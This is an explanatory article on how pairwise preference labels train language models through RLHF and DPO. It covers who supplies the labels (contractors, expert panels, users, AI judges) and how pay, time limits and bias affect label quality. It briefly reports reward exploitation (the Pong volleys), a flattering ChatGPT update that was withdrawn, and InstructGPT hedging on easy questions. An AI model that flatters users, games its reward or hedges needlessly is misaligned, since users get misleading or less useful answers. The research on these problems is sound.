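# Preference labels for pairs of model outputs: who gives them, and how their quality changes what the tuned model learns

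## How preference labels tune a model on its own text

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict text. The model can then continue almost any passage, but continuing a passage isn't the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives an example. The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. To make such a model a usable assistant, developers train it further. One method is preference tuning, in which the model writes two responses to the same prompt, a labeller judges which is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind.

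A preference label records which of two model outputs a labeller judged better. Labellers may be paid workers, experts, users or other AI models. They make random mistakes, can consistently favour a feature such as length, and differ in what they want from an answer. Each of these problems affects the tuned model differently.

### One prompt, two responses

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about a first date. He will cycle to the beach with someone he met at a festival, and he doesn't know what to bring or do there. One model's summary mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring. Another's mentions that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. Suppose a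 labeller picks the second.

The developer stores the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). This record doesn't include why the labeller preferred one response, or whether the choice was easy or close to a coin toss.

Some developers collect several pairs at once. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had each labeller rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. This saves reading time, but the pairs are not independent, so a labeller who misjudges one of nine responses affects eight pairs.

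### From choices to scores

A choice between two texts is not yet something a model can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

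Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two responses' scores is the reward gap. If the gap is 0, each response is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

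Nobody observes the scores, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to supply them. Usually this is a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training minimises the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $\Delta_\phi$ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all stored triples. The loss is small when the reward model gives the chosen response a much higher score than the rejected one.

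Suppose the reward model currently gives the "first date ever" summary 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 0.73, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. Training will widen the gap a little. If the labeller had clicked the wrong button, the loss would be 1.31 and training would narrow the gap instead, since the formula has no term for whether the label is right. The gradient would also be about 2.7 times as large, because the label contradicts the current scores.

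Labellers only choose between two outputs, but how often they choose each kind determines the size of the gap between the scores. If they prefer one kind of summary to another 73% of the time across many similar pairs, a gap of 1 fits best. Disagreement between labellers therefore shrinks the gap, whatever its cause. Whether people really choose in this way is essentially an empirical question, as Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) say in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The losses that Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues give for language models omit this adjustment.

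### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare outputs consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difficulty with absolute numbers in early trials. Scores do preserve the strength of a preference, but in the paper's tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful.

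The evidence that comparisons help the system learn is more mixed. When Christiano and colleagues tested true scores in place of comparisons, comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, where the scale of rewards varies a lot, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. So the main reasons to use comparisons concern the labellers.

Comparing two answers is also easier for a labeller than writing a good one. In *Lecture 8* of an online course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, each written by a different AI model. Most readers could choose between them in a few seconds, but far fewer could write a better poem. Neither task has an answer key.

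### Two ways to train on the labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits the reward model first and then trains the language model to score highly on it. The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A frozen copy from before this stage serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

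$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two models' probability distributions. This divergence is computed by drawing many responses from the policy, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each one than the reference model does, and averaging the results. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the KL weight β.

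In a toy case, the two date summaries are the only possible responses, and the reference model writes each half the time. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, its average score is 0.7. A policy that writes the better summary 80% of the time averages 1.0, at a KL divergence of 0.19 from the reference model. If β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.02, far less than the 0.3 gain in average score. If β is 2, the penalty is 0.39, which exceeds the gain, so a policy closer to the reference model does better overall.

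Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep it near the kind of text that the reward model judged well. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labellers judged only the style of a passage, also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, whose best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of score over β. Turned round, that relation expresses the score through the policy:

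$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(x,y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference model: the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the log-ratio where the reward used to stand gives the DPO loss:

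$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each log-ratio, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward. This reward measures how much more likely the trained model is than the base model to write that response (Im and Li, 2025, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*).

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% prediction. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen summary and halves that of the rejected one. The log-ratios now differ by 1.39. With β at 0.1, the reward gap is only 0.14 and the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 53%. To reach the earlier gap of 1, the odds between the two summaries must shift by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over two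 summaries of 40 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), this is a change of roughly an eighth in the probability of each token.

The loss depends only on those odds. It falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on the beach date also changes the probabilities of other responses that share something with the chosen summary. This is how training improves responses to new prompts, but it also means a bad label can affect responses to prompts that no labeller saw.

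### Why the pairs come from the model itself

A reward model estimates people's preferences from the responses that labellers read. As the policy changes, it starts to write text unlike those responses, and the reward model's scores for that text can be badly wrong. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. Ziegler and colleagues compared fresh labels gathered throughout training with labels on the original model's text alone. People preferred the Reddit summaries from the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time, but fresh labels made no difference on simple style tasks.

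DPO has a related problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if an older or different model wrote the pairs, training adjusts the probabilities of text that the policy no longer produces. The common remedy is to sample both responses from the model to be tuned. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on models that look for security flaws in code, describes sampling eight responses per query from the model being tuned and pairing better ones with worse ones. When a dataset comes from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first train their reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the text in the pairs.

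In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tuned two multilingual models on pairs of the models' own responses, and the benefit shrank when another model wrote the responses. Generating new pairs during training worked no better than using a fixed batch from the starting model, perhaps because training passed over the data only once and the model didn't change enough for the pairs to become outdated. Not all preference pairs come from the model being tuned. For 125,000 of the pairs used to tune OLMo 3, an openly documented model, the developers relied on model size instead of a labeller's judgement. They took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

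### How the method developed

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019. Their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, so this may be an early case of a model picking up a labelling habit. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended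 the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT came out later that year and made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) famous. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removed the reinforcement learning and made preference tuning much easier to run.

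### Where preference labels matter in 2026

Developers now tune models with both preference labels and rewards that a program can check. If a mathematics problem has a known answer or a piece of code has tests, a program can score each response without a labeller. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make tasks checkable where possible, because a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily. It also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked. Lambert describes a similar division, in which supervised examples teach format and instruction-following, preference tuning handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and checkable rewards improve performance in domains like mathematics.

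Developers add preference-based training at different stages. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used checkable rewards first and added preference-based training near the end to improve the model's language. The developers of the Index language model built over 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that preference learning helps most where people can tell better answers from worse ones but can't list the right answers in advance. For training agents, *Thomson* (2026) describes pairs taken from decision points inside long research tasks, such as whether to search before answering. Training on these pairs prepares the model for later reinforcement learning.

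A controlled experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Where and What to Reward?*, gives some idea of how much the labels add. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model several times, each time on 5,000 prompts, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program or model that checked the final answer, or from a reward model trained on human preferences. They tested mathematics on the MATH500 benchmark and conversation on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses with those of a baseline model.

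| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untuned model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| mathematics | answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| questions from many fields | answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| questions from many fields | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| open conversation | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

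Switching to a reward model adds only 4.4 points of conversational win rate on mathematics prompts, but 12.7 on questions from many fields. On open conversation, the figure reaches 61.2. Preference labels seem to matter most where responses can differ in more than the final answer. However, the judge was a language model, so some of that gain could come from preferences it shares with the reward model.

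The mathematics column is more surprising, because a reward model that was never given a reference answer came within a point of the answer check. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. On the harder AIME competition problems, the answer check scored 14.3%, slightly ahead of the 11.7% for the model trained on open conversation.

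## The people who label

Preference labels come from contractors, specialists, volunteers on comparison sites, members of research panels, and users who click in a chat window. These groups can't all judge the same things. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash knows what they wanted to find out, but a doctor is more likely to notice that the answer recommends the wrong cream.

Large AI companies buy much of their labeling work from agencies. A generalist contractor can judge whether a response follows the instructions, reads clearly and fits the developer's written guidelines. But the contractor didn't write the prompt and has to guess what its author wanted.

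As models improve, fewer people can tell whether a specialised answer is right. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published in Dawn, found that Outlier, a labelling platform owned by the data company Scale AI, offered experts in biology or the Malay language $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported top rates of $150 an hour or more for coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. According to Nieman Lab, journalists have taken work on Outlier, where tasks include grading responses for factual accuracy and grammar.

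Volunteers also label pairs on Chatbot Arena, where they type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They know what they were asking, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that these volunteers are a narrow community and ask many coding questions. When Kirk and colleagues ranked models from Arena votes and from their own, more varied panel, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with the panel and some open models did better. The panel also talked about different subjects, so differences between the two groups of people may explain only part of the gap.

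Chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down far outnumber any workforce a developer could hire. But a click usually rates one response, so it isn't yet a preference label. It also records whether the answer pleased the user, who may have no way to check it. This weakness showed in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update trained partly on such clicks.

### Project Lily

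In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts from an OpenAI labelling project. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read ChatGPT users' messages and assess the chatbot's replies.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. If two responses to the same prompt get different ratings, the pair yields a preference label.

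Ouyang and colleagues had warned that their labellers, who also hadn't written the prompts, might misread what a user intended. A written summary records how a contractor understood the prompt, though it doesn't prevent misreading. A reviewer could use it to tell a contractor who misunderstood the question from one who understood it and preferred a different answer.

Some tasks also come with a "user memories summary", which outlines what the user has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they live. It could help a contractor judge which answer suits the user, but it also exposes private details to a stranger. Some users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. OpenAI hides usernames and uses a model to remove personal information from conversations, though it acknowledges that the model misses some. Under the guides, contractors should escalate tasks that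 contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

Other developers also use human reviewers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic reviews chats from users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. An opt-in setting protects privacy, but it also limits the prompts to those from people willing to share them.

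Contractors on Project Lily are supposed to follow written rules when they label. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and the training discourages flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. A contractor is supposed to mark down a flattering answer even if they enjoy it. The label therefore reflects both OpenAI's policy and the contractor's interpretation of it, which can vary with a word like "appropriately". Written rules of this kind are common. Futurism describes leaked guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude, with sections on medical advice, hate speech and violence.

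### The team behind InstructGPT

The workforce was once much smaller. For InstructGPT, published in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written answers out of seven. They aimed for at least 75% agreement and a grade of at least six, but made the final choice by judgement.

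They wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many groups. Since the law didn't allow them to hire by demographic criteria, they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers builds the researchers' taste into the data before labelling begins. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model was aligned to their own preferences as well as the labellers', since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

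For each prompt, a labeller scored every response from one to seven, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked the responses, with ties allowed. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in the final evaluation. A careful labeller could therefore have chosen a detailed but slightly risky answer for the training data and rejected it in the final evaluation, while following the instructions both times.

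The researchers suspected that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions because they had asked labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty. For example, when asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, it listed unpredictable factors and possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely have exploded.

The team ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts, or roughly 800 per person. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second label to reveal a mistake. They kept the team small to make close communication easier. In an anonymous survey, the 19 who replied mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The team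 worked almost entirely in English. Older people and people from most of the world's countries had little or no part in the labeling.

### Working conditions

Many labellers today describe conditions very different from sharing a chat room with the researchers. In 2025 AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and the sample included search raters and content writers as well as people who compare model responses. The survey's percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for labellers in general. They are more useful for showing how working conditions could affect a label.

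The median wage was $15 an hour. Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A worker for Telus, another agency, said time beyond the estimate went unpaid. Under such a rule, a labeller who looks up a doubtful claim earns less per hour than one who picks the answer that sounds right. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian article in which Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic give a similar account. One of them had ten minutes per task. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former employees.

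When the standards behind quality scores are unclear, workers have a reason to choose the response they expect a reviewer to choose, even if they disagree. Only 14% of the workers in the union survey found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and some said that nobody explained why their work had been rejected. A former Outlier worker with a business background said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their answer down, and that managers advised completing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing.

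Over a third of respondents called their training ineffective, and only 13% said they were never given tasks they were inadequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. OpenAI had generally told its InstructGPT raters to skip such cases. A rater who understands an answer's prose but not its chemistry will base the label on the prose.

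Pay is lower still in other countries. AFP interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told AFP that most labellers live in low-wage countries, are aged 18 to 30 and earn little for their level of education. Scale AI replied that it pays at least the local minimum wage. AFP's article, published in Dawn, covers the whole data-labelling industry, including people who outline wounds in crime-scene photographs, so it isn't direct evidence about preference labels.

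These accounts come from workers, and researchers have measured much less. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation in general, cites evidence that strict viewing-time limits reduce performance, and that long sessions without breaks cause fatigue and make answers more variable. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people checked an AI model's annotations and some received performance-based pay. The overall results were "somewhat ambiguous". Participants spent 55 seconds on average whether their answer was right or wrong, and those who took longer in total were more likely to make unnecessary corrections. So a developer can't judge label quality from time alone. Measuring how much these conditions matter for preference labels would require an experiment that varied pay or time limits for people choosing between model responses.

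The kind of error matters as well as the amount. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a labeller who judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. Half of the random labels match the choice the person would have made with care, so someone who judges 80% of pairs carefully reverses only 10% of their labels. These errors don't favour any particular kind of output, whereas a rushed labeller who relies on length or a confident tone makes errors that favour longer or more confident outputs.

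Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could also push labels in one direction. If many raters work under the same strain, their preferences might shift together, perhaps towards responses that quickly offer strong emotional validation. Adding more labels from the same workplace wouldn't remove this bias. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Workers may rotate between those jobs and preference ranking, so strain from those jobs could affect how they rank responses.

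### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Some contractors use a chatbot to do the work for them. A week after the Project Lily story, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that agencies had dismissed several people for this. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand workers. One admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said agencies had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, but there is no count. Mercor, an agency that employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

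The agencies rely on other contractors to catch workers who use AI. An internal document tells these reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They mustn't tell suspected workers what raised the suspicion. Reviewers will probably miss careful cheats and sometimes accuse honest workers, since people also work fast when they are good at a task or short of time.

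When a contractor secretly pastes a pair into a chatbot, the chatbot's preferences are recorded as human ones, and the model is tuned on them. Developers often use AI models as labellers on purpose, but then they know which model gave the labels and can test it. If many contractors secretly use the same chatbot, they will tend to submit the same mistakes, and their agreement will make those labels look reliable.

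A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices are wrong about half the time and dilute everyone else's labels. Reliably picking the worse response does more damage, because it reverses nearly every label and roughly cancels a careful colleague's work on similar pairs. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. One person probably doesn't make much difference, but the overall effect depends on how many others do the same.

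### Panels recruited for breadth

Contractors apply a developer's idea of a good response. Some researchers have instead asked people which responses they themselves prefer, and have tried to recruit a wider range of people.

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for the PRISM dataset. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and paid £9 an hour. Participants first described their backgrounds, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what counted as good, but they instructed the models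 to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

Each rating links to the rater's pseudonymous profile, so other researchers can check whether people with different backgrounds chose differently. For the United Kingdom and the United States, Kirk and colleagues matched samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies to keep countries with many Prolific workers from dominating the sample. The panel still skews White, Western and educated, and it includes only English speakers.

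Researchers at Meta built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a labelling company, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Participants chose the best of four responses and were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". The researchers used attention tests and audited the written explanations that came with 44% of the choices. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can see where people disagree about identical text, which isn't possible with one labeller per prompt.

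Zhang and colleagues compare the two panels with HH, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each average below is the number of comparisons divided by the number of people.

| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Average per person | Not in English | Subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% | none |
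| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% | 473 people, US and UK |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% | 2,215 people, five countries |

One person's habits count for much more in HH, where the average labeller supplied nearly 1% of all the comparisons.

A broad panel also needs varied responses to choose from. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one. People who prefer the religious answer can't express that if the model writes four secular ones. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people differed widely in the values they preferred in responses. The English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote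 four responses in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets included any response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Community Alignment therefore uses this kind of request for three of the four opening responses and adds one ordinary response. The range of responses also made a large difference in training. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards traditional values. A judge preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 56% of the time when training used PRISM's original responses, and 81% of the time when it used the deliberately varied ones. An AI model supplied both the labels and the final judgements, so this experiment isolates the effect of the available responses from the effect of who labels them.

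Community Alignment leaves out everyone outside its five countries, and its balanced subset doesn't correct for education or region within them. Both panels also consist of people who take paid tasks online, so they exclude anyone who would never sign up for such work, however carefully the researchers match age, gender and ethnicity.

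## AI models as labellers

Developers can also ask a language model to choose between two responses. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), though the labels also work with DPO. Lambert describes AI labels as replacing or supplementing human preference labels. Developers later used the same set-up to evaluate finished models and to score responses against written rubrics.

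### How a model produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get a preference label from a language model. The labeller's prompt contains instructions, the original text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. The instructions may list criteria, such as accuracy and coverage for a summary. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be a 1 or a 2. A program takes the model's probabilities for these two tokens and rescales them to add up to one.

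Suppose the labeller sees the two summaries of the beach date, with the "first date ever" summary as number 1. It gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.14, which become 0.8 and 0.2. The developer can record a plain win for summary 1, or keep the 0.8 as a soft label. With a soft label $p$, the reward model's loss on the pair is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

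where $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of summary 1. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which for 0.8 means a gap of 1.39. A plain win has no such resting point, and training on it keeps widening the gap. So a soft label can record how close the choice was, which a single human click can't.

Some of that 0.8 may be due to the summary being listed first. Lee and colleagues therefore query the model again with the order reversed and average the two results. If the model then gives 0.6 to the other summary, which is now listed first, the "first date ever" summary gets 0.4, and its final label is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6.

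A little algebra shows what averaging can and can't repair. Let $g$ be the advantage that a response's content gives it, measured in log-odds, and let $b$ be the advantage of coming first. The averaged label is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(g+b) + \sigma(g-b)\big]$$

If the two responses are equally good ($g = 0$), the averaged label is exactly 0.5, however large $b$ is. If $g$ is 1, a labeller with no position bias would give 0.73, while averaging gives 0.69 when $b$ is 1 and only 0.52 when $b$ is 4. Averaging removes the lean towards one position, but when $b$ is large it also removes most of the information about which response was better.

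The labeller can also write out its reasoning before it chooses. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, this and a detailed list of criteria together raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. Worked examples didn't help, and including eight of them in the prompt lowered agreement to 69.8%. The labeller's size made more difference. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 reached 78.0% and the smallest 62.7%. Human labellers agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in this dataset, but the tests used only pairs where the human had been confident, which are probably easier.

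### Constitutional AI and the first comparison with human labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced AI labelling at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. To train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, they kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had a model supply all 182,831 labels for harmlessness.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) describes a method in which an assistant first criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and a model is trained on the rewrites. That model then produces two responses to each harmful prompt, and an AI labeller chooses between them according to one of 16 written principles, drawn at random for each pair. Under one principle, the labeller picks whichever response sounds more like "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

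Soft labels, which record the probability that the labeller prefers one response, worked much better than plain wins and losses. When the labeller reasoned first, however, it usually picked a winner in its reasoning, so its probability was close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target reward gap to 0.41 in either direction. Without the clamp, the tuned models gave more extreme responses.

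Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. But the human labels came from an earlier project whose workers chose the less harmful response, which was often evasive. The crowdworkers who judged the final models had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objections. Some of the AI labels' advantage may therefore come from criteria closer to those used in the final test.

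A year later, Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels directly. They took existing human-labelled datasets, had PaLM 2 label the same kinds of pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. People preferred the AI-labelled policy's summaries to those of an untuned baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-labelled policy. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmful prompts, people rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the baseline.

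The reward model trained on AI labels predicted unseen human choices between summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 67.8% to 76.0%. Yet the final policies tied, so how often a labeller agrees with humans is evidently an imperfect guide to how much people will like the policy trained on its labels.

These experiments used models that are now far out of date. Today's labellers are much more capable, but so are the models whose responses they compare.

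### Favouring a position or a family

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the two responses and counting how often a labeller chose the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When the largest model repeated a position, it was nearly always the first, while for the two smaller models it was nearly always the second. A developer therefore can't assume that a new labeller will favour the same position as the last one.

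In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models released in 2024. Across 9,312 judgements, swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner on 55.4% of pairs, and on 78.8% for Google's Gemma 2. Ordinary indecision can't explain rates this high. If a labeller picked response A with probability $p$ in either order, independently each time, its two choices would conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half.

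The same experiment measured whether labellers favour text from their own model family. Models from each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers, and no model judged its own text. Awuni and colleagues compared how much support the same answers received from different labellers, since a Qwen labeller, for example, might favour Qwen's answers simply because they are better.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's labeller (%) | Average support from the other three (%) |
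|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 |

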